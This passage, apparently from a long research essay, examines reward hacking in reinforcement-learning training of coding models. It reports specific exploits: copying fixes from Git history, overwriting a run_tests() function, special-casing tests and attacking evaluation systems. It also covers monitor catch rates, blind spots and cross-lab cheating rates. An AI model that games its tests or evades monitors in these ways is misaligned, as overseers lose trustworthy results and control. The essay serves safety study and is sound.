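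Such flaws stop honest solutions from earning the reward. They don't let a hack through, but a hack may then be the only way to earn the reward.

### How a rare hack can take most of the reward

Models do find gaps of this kind during training. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models in early runs looked up the fix in the project's Git history, the record of changes to its code. Others copied the missing function from leftover build files. The developers then deleted these sources and protected the test files.

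Rajan looked for the same problem in published training data. One research project had released 5,016 successful attempts at fixing bugs, which it had used to train a coding model. It included an attempt only if it passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan examined 873 attempts whose patches differed from the correct fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong. Two further AI reviews gave a range of 6.4 to 10.5 percent, but no person labelled any case. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table. Others seem to be ordinary incomplete repairs, so 6.9 percent is a rate of false positives, and the rate of hacking is lower.

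A few false positives may do little harm. In an experiment Rajan cites, training on short Python problems with leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. Whether a hack matters depends on how often honest attempts succeed on the same task.

Let *s* be the probability that an attempt succeeds honestly, and *h* the probability that it passes by a hack that nothing catches. The hacks' share of rewarded attempts is then

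*h* ÷ (*s* + *h*)

The table below shows how the hacks' share changes as the task gets harder, if *h* is 0.02. The last column shows how many of the hacks a monitor would have to catch to bring that share down to 5 percent.

| Honest success (*s*) | Hacks' share of rewarded attempts | Hacks a monitor must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | None |
| 0.02 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 99.5% |

To keep hacks to no more than 5 percent of rewarded attempts, there must be at least nineteen honest successes for each uncaught hack. The probability of an uncaught hack can therefore be at most *s*/19, where *s* is the probability of an honest success. When *s* is 0.02, that limit is about 0.001, roughly one-twentieth of the original hack probability of 0.02, so the monitor has to catch about 95 percent of hacks.

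Adding easy tasks helps less than one might expect. If a developer trains equally on the easiest and hardest tasks in the table, hacks make up 6 percent of all rewarded attempts. But DeepSeek-AI's advantage formula gives each pass more weight when passes are rare, so with large groups of attempts, hacks would receive about 24 percent of the total upward adjustment.

Monitors from 2025 fell short of these catch rates. Zhong and colleagues asked AI models to find cheating in attempts at their impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of it on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on bugs in large projects. If *s* and *h* are both 0.02, hacks make up 10 percent of the rewarded attempts when a monitor catches 89 percent of them, and 26 percent when it catches 65 percent. Newer monitors may do better if models do not learn to hide their cheating.

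Developers do train on tasks this hard. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a model to pass a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reached about 70 percent.

A measured pass rate includes hacks, so a task can look suitable for training even if its honest success rate seems to fall outside this range. The hardest task in the table has an honest success rate of 0.002, but its measured pass rate would be 0.022. An impossible task with the same hack would have a pass rate of 0.02, and every reward would go to a hack. Asking a person to try the task without seeing the answer would expose the impossible task, but not the very hard one.

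Stricter tests may not reduce the share of rewarded attempts that are hacks. Suppose that *s* and *h* are both 0.02, and a new test blocks half the hacks but also rejects half the honest repairs. Hacks still make up 50 percent of rewarded attempts. This is a risk when AI writes the tests, since Rajan found that 61.9 percent of AI-written repair tests failed on the correct fix.

### The Qwen Team's experiment

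*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed public account of a developer trying to close these gaps during training. It names three requirements that the team believes no existing verifier meets all at once. *Scalability* means scoring attempts takes few enough resources to be practical in training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intention the score reflects. *Robustness* is whether the score stays faithful while a model is being trained to maximise it.

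The team built an AI judge of training tasks to improve faithfulness. The judge explores the software, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Different versions of the judge scored 91 to 95 on whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched them. The version with the best score on matching had also seen examples and the correct fix. Training on the tasks that the judge approved improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

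For robustness, the Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the Git histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then classified its model's attempts under these conditions. Attempts that searched the Git history passed 56.6 percent of the time and those that tampered with the evaluation passed 41.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent overall. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up 4.3 percent of the total, but 72.3 percent of them passed.

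The team infers that the clean-up removed much of the advantage the known leaks gave. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because models may tamper mostly on tasks they cannot solve. A pass rate of 41.5 percent on such tasks could still be far above what the models would achieve honestly.

The team next added a monitor to the training itself. The monitor records every command, network request and edited file, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when one matches. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. If a new trick recurs, the team adds it to the list.

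The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed the tests on three sets of bugs, with and without this monitor in training.

| Benchmark | Passed by hacking, no monitor | Passed by hacking, monitor | Passed cleanly, no monitor | Passed cleanly, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 | 0.70 | 36.49 | 64.98 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 | 0.84 | 50.73 | 66.33 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61 | 0.13 | 33.43 | 50.27 |
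| Average | 28.57 | 0.56 | 40.22 | 60.53 |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, but clean passes rose by half. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, clean performance dropped sharply late in training even though the test score could keep rising.

The same monitor penalized hacking and measured it. A pass counts as clean if it matches no pattern on the monitor's list, so a pass that used an unlisted trick would count as clean. The true rate of hacking could therefore be higher than 0.56 percent. The rise in clean passes could also come from unlisted tricks, though a model that had merely switched to them would have had to find them on all three benchmarks.

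The result weakens the claim that good checks cost too much, as a description of 2026. The team gives no price for the monitor, but it mostly matches logs against a list and uses AI to review a sample.

The experiment also gives the verifier-cost claim some support, because cleaning the environment once was not enough and the team had to keep updating the list. The team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve, but a few training runs on one family of models are limited evidence for such a general conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it applies only to fixed rewards. If a developer could keep rewards effective by spending the same modest sum on updates for every generation of models, the team would be right about fixed rewards, but the verifier-cost claim would be false. To test that claim, the team would have to report how much work the updates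 took and whether that amount grew.

### What developers pay

The people Barber and Denain consulted mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website for an agent to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". Several described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, because good supervisors are hard to find. A shortage of skilled people may therefore limit checking before money does.

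Checks look less expensive beside the cost of training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. If the task itself costs $1,000, doubling its price to get better checks would raise the total from $3,400 to $4,400, or 29 percent. They also mention reports that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion.

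The $2,400 figure comes from Mechanize, which sells training tasks and so benefits if developers pay more for them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* forecasts "a few thousand dollars per task" after a roughly fivefold rise within a year. Mechanize expected the rise because attempts were getting longer, from about 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on SWE-bench Verified to about 100,000 on newer tasks.

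If that forecast is roughly right, it counts against the third premise. Developers who spend five times as much on computing for each task can also spend five times as much on checking it, and checking would take up the same share of the budget. The cost of a monitor that reads every attempt would grow in step with this budget, since it also rises with the length of the attempts. The third premise would hold only if the cost of good checks grew faster than spending on the tasks themselves.

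Some audits have been cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on AI models to attack and check the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or about 29 cents a task, plus a few hours of computing. Repairs cost more. The overhaul of SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours, an average of 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks. At an illustrative $150 an hour, that is $83 a task, well below the usual price of a new task. But 23 of the 100 repaired tasks that Rajan attacked still accepted a bad patch, and nobody has published the cost of fixing the remaining flaws.

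### Whether stronger models hack more

The third premise is that preventing hacking takes more resources as models get stronger and tasks get harder. Rogero reviews four comparisons that each apply the same check to different models, and calls the results mixed.

The clearest increase comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) compares each model's score in a standard test environment with its score after Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, the difference was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, but 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 lost 0.3, 4.3 and 9.1 points. OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

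An AI auditor also judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro. Retrieved fixes therefore accounted for about 55 points of the model's 87.1 percent score, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points. Apparently Opus 4.8 could solve most of those problems honestly and looked up the answer anyway. The arithmetic above uses a hack rate of 2 percent on every task, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a strong model may hack often even where honest work would succeed.

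Preventing it was simple. Cursor replaced each project's history with a single starting version, restored the original history for scoring, and blocked all network traffic except to approved sources of software packages. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later history from their own copies. Jain's comparison therefore supports the idea that stronger models exploit the same check more, but it doesn't show that the check becomes harder to fix.

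Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more on the impossible tasks, except among Claude models, where the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The kind of task mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the large-project bugs with one altered test value, but on only 2.9 percent of short programming problems altered in the same way. Letting the models hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating on another set of large-project bugs from 54 to 9 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

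Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite about capability in *SpecBench*. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests used queries that did both. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gap between the two scores was smaller.

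Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it also includes plain inability. A weak model may build features that work separately but fail together, without trying to game anything. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the test inputs. The gap also grew with the size of the task, by about 27 points in the worst tenth of runs for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

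Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* shows that capability alone explains little about how often models use exploits. Among its 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed similar shares of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in 11.8 percent of runs. Exploit rates tracked the style of training more closely than task completion, which bears on the recipe claim.

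Thaman then made the honest route longer, raising the median for successful honest runs from 12 tool calls to 23, and left the shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 percent for Opus 4.5. An increase as small as Opus 4.5's could be chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be. The arithmetic above therefore understates the problem of hacking on hard tasks, since it keeps the hack rate fixed while honest success falls.

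| Comparison | Effect of a stronger or newer model | Effect of a harder or larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | More hacking in Claude models, little change in OpenAI's | Not varied directly |
| Zhong and colleagues | Usually more, but less in newer Claude models | More in large projects |
| Zhao and colleagues | Smaller gap | Larger gap |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | No consistent effect | More in all 13 models |

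Part of the disagreement about capability comes from what each test measures. Capability raises both *s* and the ability to hack. Zhong and colleagues' tasks are impossible, so honest success is zero by design and a stronger model can only show more skill at cheating. Zhao and colleagues' tasks are possible, so a stronger model can close the gap by building working software.

The effect of harder tasks is more consistent and supports the third premise better. Developers need harder tasks as models improve, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes. They will therefore keep training near the level of difficulty where hacking is most competitive with honest work.

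None of the four comparisons measures what it would cost to keep the exploit rate down as models improve. Where researchers tried to lower the rate, inexpensive changes reduced it substantially. In Thaman's benchmark, measures such as stricter formats, protected files and less access to information that the task did not require cut it by 87.7 percent, to an average of 0.8 percent. Thaman expects such measures to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations keep improving along with models, but this is a forecast, since the benchmark tested only one round of hardening.

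### Using AI to make checking cheaper

The main reply to the verifier-cost claim is that progress that makes models better at hacking also makes them better at finding hacks. If better detection lowers the cost of checking as fast as better hacking raises it, the third premise is false.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the original SWE-bench Pro, supports this reply. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while five engineers per task, working in parallel, found 249. OpenAI concludes that models can now reveal flaws that used to be too expensive to look for.

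The agents did worst at identifying weak tests, which let an incomplete repair pass and are the flaw that matters most for hacking. Engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, while the agents' process did so in 4.1 percent. The Qwen Team's judge had a similar weakness, since it assessed instructions much better than it assessed whether the tests matched them. Rajan reports on an AI judge that had to decide whether new tests would block particular bad patches. Of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check, 30 were wrong. The judge also declared seven faulty tasks repaired, but only one was.

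Running the code removes much of this uncertainty. A new test is useful if the correct fix passes it and the bad patch fails it, and a computer can check both without human judgment. Using this rule, Rajan's automated process produced working tests for 290 of 324 bad patches in one set of training data. Rajan also cites a method in which AI models take turns attacking and repairing a benchmark's checks. This method lowered the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

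These results are strong evidence that AI makes some checking cheaper. But a test that blocks one bad patch may accept another, and the rule needs a correct fix to compare with. Developers have such a fix when they build a task from a bug that somebody has already repaired, but not when they want a model to do something new.

AI can also reduce the computing needed to score attempts. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained a coding model without letting its attempts finish or running the tests during training. Instead, a judge model scored the unfinished attempts against a checklist for each task. The trained model solved 51.6 percent of new problems, compared with 49.7 percent after ordinary training on complete attempts, and training used 52.7 percent fewer tokens. But when the researchers compared pairs of attempts, the checklist agreed with the tests only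 about 60 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They had also built the checklists from earlier attempts that the tests had scored, so the method still depends on somebody getting the tests right. Using less computing also doesn't necessarily make the score harder to hack.

Users are another source of inexpensive checks. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 working sessions between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. Only 3.5 percent of replies showed approval and 20.0 percent showed rejection, but the engineers had given these judgements in the course of their ordinary work. A model trained on them scored 28.1 percent on one internal benchmark, compared with 14.8 percent for a simpler use of the same sessions. However, users can only reject a hack that they notice, and they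 might not notice a special case for one guest's dates until the next leap year.

Checking remains hardest for large, open-ended projects. The Qwen Team asked AI evaluators to judge whole programs that other models had written from a description. Early evaluators often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program's bugs before scoring it. Adding instructions helped at first, but a longer list made the evaluator worse. Given up to four versions of the same program, the best evaluator picked the one with the highest test score 70.4 percent of the time. That is good enough to improve a training set, as the team did, but far below the 95 percent that a monitor would need on a task where honest success is as rare as hacking.

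## Whether hacking came from the training recipes of 2024 and 2025

Better monitoring is only one way to reduce hacking. Developers could also change the parts of training that taught models to hack, and the recipe claim predicts that this would be enough. Explanations of this kind usually blame five choices that developers made when they first trained reasoning models on a large scale. Each could help a hack on the hotel's booking software to earn reward:

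| Choice | How it helps a hack |
|---|---|
| Leaky environments | The finished repair is somewhere in the project's files or history, and the model can copy it |
| Tests that the model can see or edit | The model can write a special case for each test or change the expected answers |
| Unsolvable tasks in the mix | No honest attempt passes, so any reward goes to a hack |
| Prompts silent about shortcuts | Nothing in the task tells the model that a shortcut is unwelcome |
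| No check on conduct | An altered test earns as much as a real fix |

The first four can change without extra checking of attempts. Correcting the fifth requires more checking, so a resulting fall in hacking does not support the strong recipe claim.

### What documents of the period confirm

Developers have been fairly open about leaked solutions. The Maco-RL developers and the Qwen Team both described removing finished fixes from their Git histories. NIST, the US standards agency, pointed out the same problem in evaluations, where agents tested on SWE-bench Verified could look up a fix in newer versions of the same software.

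The best evidence about weak tests comes from Anthropic. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, an online summary of the work, adds that the environments came unmodified from the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and were vulnerable to known hacks. This fits Anthropic's explanation that Sonnet 3.7 was rewarded in training for writing code that special-cased tests. So for one released model, there is evidence that its training environments were flawed, that it was rewarded for exploiting the flaws, and that it learned to hack as a result.

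Nobody has published what share of the tasks in a commercial training mix are unsolvable. Even after careful screening, at least 16 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct repairs, so training tasks built from public software may well have been worse.

An unsolvable task can also provoke drastic behaviour in a finished model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes a security exercise that had no solution because staff had misconfigured it. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

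Evidence about prompts comes mostly from tests of finished models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security exercises under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs when the prompt did not mention cheating, and in 8.5 percent when it listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. The lack of a warning therefore accounts for much of the cheating on these exercises, but not all of it. It is less clear whether the same warnings would work during training, because a model that ignored them and passed would be rewarded for doing so.

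The absence of any check on conduct needs little proof, since purely outcome-based training has none by definition.

These documents show that the faults existed. It is harder to determine how much of the hacking came from them, but comparing models before and after training is one way to try.

### Four open models before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made this comparison for four open models and found that all four hacked more after reasoning training. The before-and-after pairs were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3.

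The researchers tested them in eight settings, only three of which involved coding. In one, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can record a colleague's sale as its own. In another, a customer service assistant can withhold the link to a feedback form from an angry customer. In a third, the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.

OLMo had the smallest rise, 32 percent, followed by DeepSeek at 56 percent. OLMo's first model had already learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which explains the small rise. Averaged over the models, exploit rates rose in seven of the eight settings, and far more in coding (301 percent) than elsewhere (43 percent).

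These rises are relative. A 301 percent rise means that the rate roughly quadrupled, and a 43 percent rise would take a rate of 30 percent to about 43 percent. Relative rises look large when the starting rate is small, and some starting rates were small more because the first models lacked ability than because they were honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that these models had trouble making any progress in complicated settings such as data entry, one of the three coding settings, so they could not hack them either. Part of the 301 percent rise therefore came from later models being more capable.

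Even so, a rise across four developers is good evidence that reasoning training, as developers carried it out up to 2025, makes models more likely to hack. It doesn't show whether outcome scoring itself caused the rise, because the rest of the recipe changed at the same time. The first model in each pair had none of this training, and the second had all of it: the scoring, the mathematics and coding tasks, any leaks in those tasks and, for some models, further training with reward models. If every developer used leaky coding tasks, four pairs are no better than one for separating the effect of the scoring from the effect of the leaks.

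Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise comes from exploits that earned reward in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. If the rewarded exploits are responsible, that would support the claim that hacking came from the recipes, but if the reasoning style is responsible, removing exploits from the training environments would not be enough.

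A separate test gives a little support to the idea that the reasoning style is responsible. All six models with adjustable reasoning length exploited their tasks more often at the high setting than at the low one, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. But the two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting, which is hard to explain if reasoning leads to the hacks.

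### The same training with and without a loophole

None of the four pairs compares the same model trained twice with outcome scoring, once in a leaky environment and once in a sound one. *Steering RL Training* describes such an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The task was to solve programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checked the answers. In the leaky version, the model's code ran after the code that defined this function, so the model could replace the function with one that always passed. The prompt named the function but did not mention that the model could replace it.

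Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts, or about once every four steps with batches of 256 attempts. That was enough for the model to discover the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and by the end of training it hacked in 79 percent of attempts. The researchers changed the function's name for the final evaluation, so the model had learned more than a fixed phrase.

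The same training without the loophole produced almost no hacking. Both setups used the same problems and outcome-based scoring, and differed only in whether the model could overwrite the tests. Hacking through this loophole therefore came from the training recipe, and a developer can prevent it with almost no effort by running code in a different order.

However, the experiment was small. It used one loophole, one model with its reasoning mode switched off, and 200 training steps. The researchers counted only attempts to tamper with the test function, so they would have missed any other bad behavior in a model trained without the loophole.

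They then left the loophole open and tried to stop the model from learning to use it. A monitor flagged suspected hacks, which they handled in one of two ways. The *penalty* deducted as many points for a flagged attempt as a correct answer earns, while *screening* excluded the attempt from training.

| Training | Attempts that hacked afterwards |
|---|---|
| No loophole | About 0% |
| Loophole, no intervention | 79% |
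| Loophole, perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% |
| Loophole, perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% |
| Loophole, 90 percent accurate monitor, penalty | 15% |
| Loophole, probe, penalty | 0% |

The penalty worked better than screening. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four runs with screening and in one with the penalty. The advantage formula may explain the difference. In a group of sixteen attempts with two honest passes, a penalised hack scores 0 and gets an advantage of −0.38, so training makes it less likely. Screening doesn't have this effect. It also lets through attempts that both solve the problem and replace the test function, so training continues to reinforce the replacement.

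The 90 percent accurate monitor fails because the hacks it misses still earn reward. If it misses one hack in ten, the average hack scores 0.1. On a problem that the model solves without hacking less than a tenth of the time, that score is above the group's average, so training keeps reinforcing the hack. The 15 percent in the table is an average over three runs, and the model learned to hack in only one of them.

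The *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, did better, though its accuracy was only about 80 percent. The researchers suspect it reacts to signs that come before a hack but have not confirmed this. A fourth monitor, an inexpensive language model acting as judge, was right only about half the time in training. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection, because it caught 85 to 95 percent of hacks, but it also flagged so many honest answers that the model being trained learned less programming.

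These interventions are partly a matter of the training recipe and partly a matter of how hard it is to check the model's work. The perfect monitor ran the true tests on every attempt, and a developer who can do that has no need to leave a loophole in training. The probe is more realistic, but it needed a fifth graphics processor and half an hour more per run, or about 46 percent more computing, though the researchers expect that a better implementation would be much faster. Two of the monitors also seem to have become less reliable during training. In runs where hacking broke out, their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end, and in one such run the answers had grown longer, which made them harder for the judge to assess.

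### Permission to hack

*Inoculation prompting* needs no monitor. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that presents hacking as acceptable or even asks for it, and remove the instruction before release. The idea is that a model that hacks because the prompt allows it learns something narrower than a model that hacks against its instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on the environments from Sonnet 3.7's training. They first taught a pretrained model about hacking strategies, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents that made up about 1 percent of the text in further training. The model then learned to hack during reinforcement learning and began to misbehave in ways unrelated to tests, such as cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to share its developer's aims. Adding one line to the training prompt that made hacking acceptable cut this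 wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases.

This result concerns what hacking leads to, though it is often taken as a cure for hacking itself. The model kept hacking in training, and, as *Steering RL Training* points out, MacDiarmid and colleagues did not measure how often it hacked once the line was removed. *Steering RL Training* measured this on Qwen3-4B and found that some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost as much as without the intervention. The prompt that protected best also described the loophole, which a developer could not do for a loophole that nobody has found. That prompt also reduced programming skill the most.

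Inoculation prompting is useful for testing the recipe claim because it changes neither the scoring nor the checks. If a few words in the prompt change how often the finished model hacks, the scoring alone does not determine the rate, which is the weak recipe claim. Even the uneven results on Qwen3-4B support it.

The text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning may also affect how much it hacks. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes preliminary work at Anthropic in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack without demonstrating it. Hacking went up or down depending on the content of the documents. MacDiarmid and colleagues used similar documents to prepare their model, so their experiment does not establish that Sonnet 3.7's environments would have produced as much hacking on their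 own.

### Confining the hacks to removable parts

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, address a weakness of penalties, which is that a model can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to discard.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on, and score the attempts as usual.
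3. If the monitor flags an attempt, change only the neurons in the second set. Otherwise, change both sets.
4. Meanwhile, train the first set alone on different tasks where hacking is impossible.
5. At the end, delete the second set.

The monitor doesn't affect the score. A hack it misses gets the same score as one it catches, so training doesn't favor hacks that the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine given whole numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It returns its solution and the function that tests it, so it can cheat by making the test trivial, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected every trivial test and nothing else. Before the experiment, the researchers had prepared the model with examples, after which it hacked in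 4.7 percent of attempts.

Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests most of the time. Penalizing attempts flagged by a monitor eliminated trivial tests, but the model then removed the rule against reusing numbers in about 26 percent of attempts, none of which the monitor flagged. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

With GRAFT, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38 percent of attempts during training. Once the researchers deleted the second set of neurons, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate in a version of the game with no way to cheat was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Hacks that the monitor could not detect never became common, probably because trivial tests still earned full reward and other hacks could not earn more. Deleting the second set did not help much when both sets had learned from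 every attempt, since the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time.

This comes close to the case of two laboratories with identical verifiers. The tasks, the scoring and the monitor were the same, and changing how training used the monitor's verdicts cut hacking from 26 percent to almost nothing. The match is imperfect because GRAFT also used a second set of tasks where hacking was impossible, and somebody has to build those tasks. Training on them alone, however, improved the model's play only slightly.

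The evidence is still limited. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and simple monitors whose blind spots the researchers had designed. A test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained it to imitate recorded attempts, without reinforcement learning. In one variant of the arithmetic game, where only half the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

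### Loopholes that a model hardly used

All these experiments start from a model that readily learns to hack. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes how hard it can be to produce such a model. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable verifier. The easiest exploit was to put a particular phrase in a comment. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out each exploit.

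The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one typical run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the rise in that measure came from honest solutions with bugs that a weak verifier had passed.

So a model can train against scores with many loopholes and hardly exploit them. This counts against the view that outcome scoring with a weak verifier is sufficient for hacking. But a model from the same family learned to hack in every run of the experiment with the overwritten test function. The likeliest reason for the difference is how easy the exploits were to find. In that experiment, every problem had the same loophole, involving a function that the prompt names, so training had many chances to reinforce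 one trick. EleutherAI's experiment, with twenty-six exploits and disguised hints, offered few such chances. If so, EleutherAI's result is partly due to the length of the run, and the model might have found the exploits in a much longer one. Commercial training can be much longer; DeepSeek-AI's run, for example, had 5.3 million attempts.

The starting model also matters. EleutherAI also trained models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of the exploits. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. The two models were about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS did so more readily. Something in their earlier training must account for this, though EleutherAI does not know what.

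### Laboratories and dates compared

Comparisons of commercial models cover far more capable systems, but nobody outside the developers knows how the recipes differ. AISI counted attempted cheating in its security exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Looking up the answer online or attacking the evaluation software counted as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, and that the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent across the models. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that labelled the runs may have missed some cases.

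With 475 runs per model, the margin of error is about two to three percentage points, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is real but small. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how much a model cheats. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on ruling out one other explanation, capability, in a handful of models, rather than on experiments that varied the training.

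In June 2026, METR detected a record cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol. This rules out the simplest version of the recipe claim, in which developers corrected the mistakes of 2024 and 2025 and the problem ended, but those mistakes may have persisted. METR also believes that its software's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much cheating it observes, so some of Sol's rate may reflect the test.

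The widest differences are on the tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal reports that its reward-hacking scenarios span 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Developer | Rate |
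|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. The individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank relative to GPT-6.2 Sol is uncertain. But the difference between scores of 1 and 60 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

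Differences between one company's models are more informative than differences between companies, since a developer's methods and budget probably change less from one model to the next. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, compared with 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Both developers evidently changed something that affects the rate of cheating, possibly the environments, the prompts, later stages of training or the amount of checking. Google's models may also differ in size and purpose.

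### The case for the recipe claim

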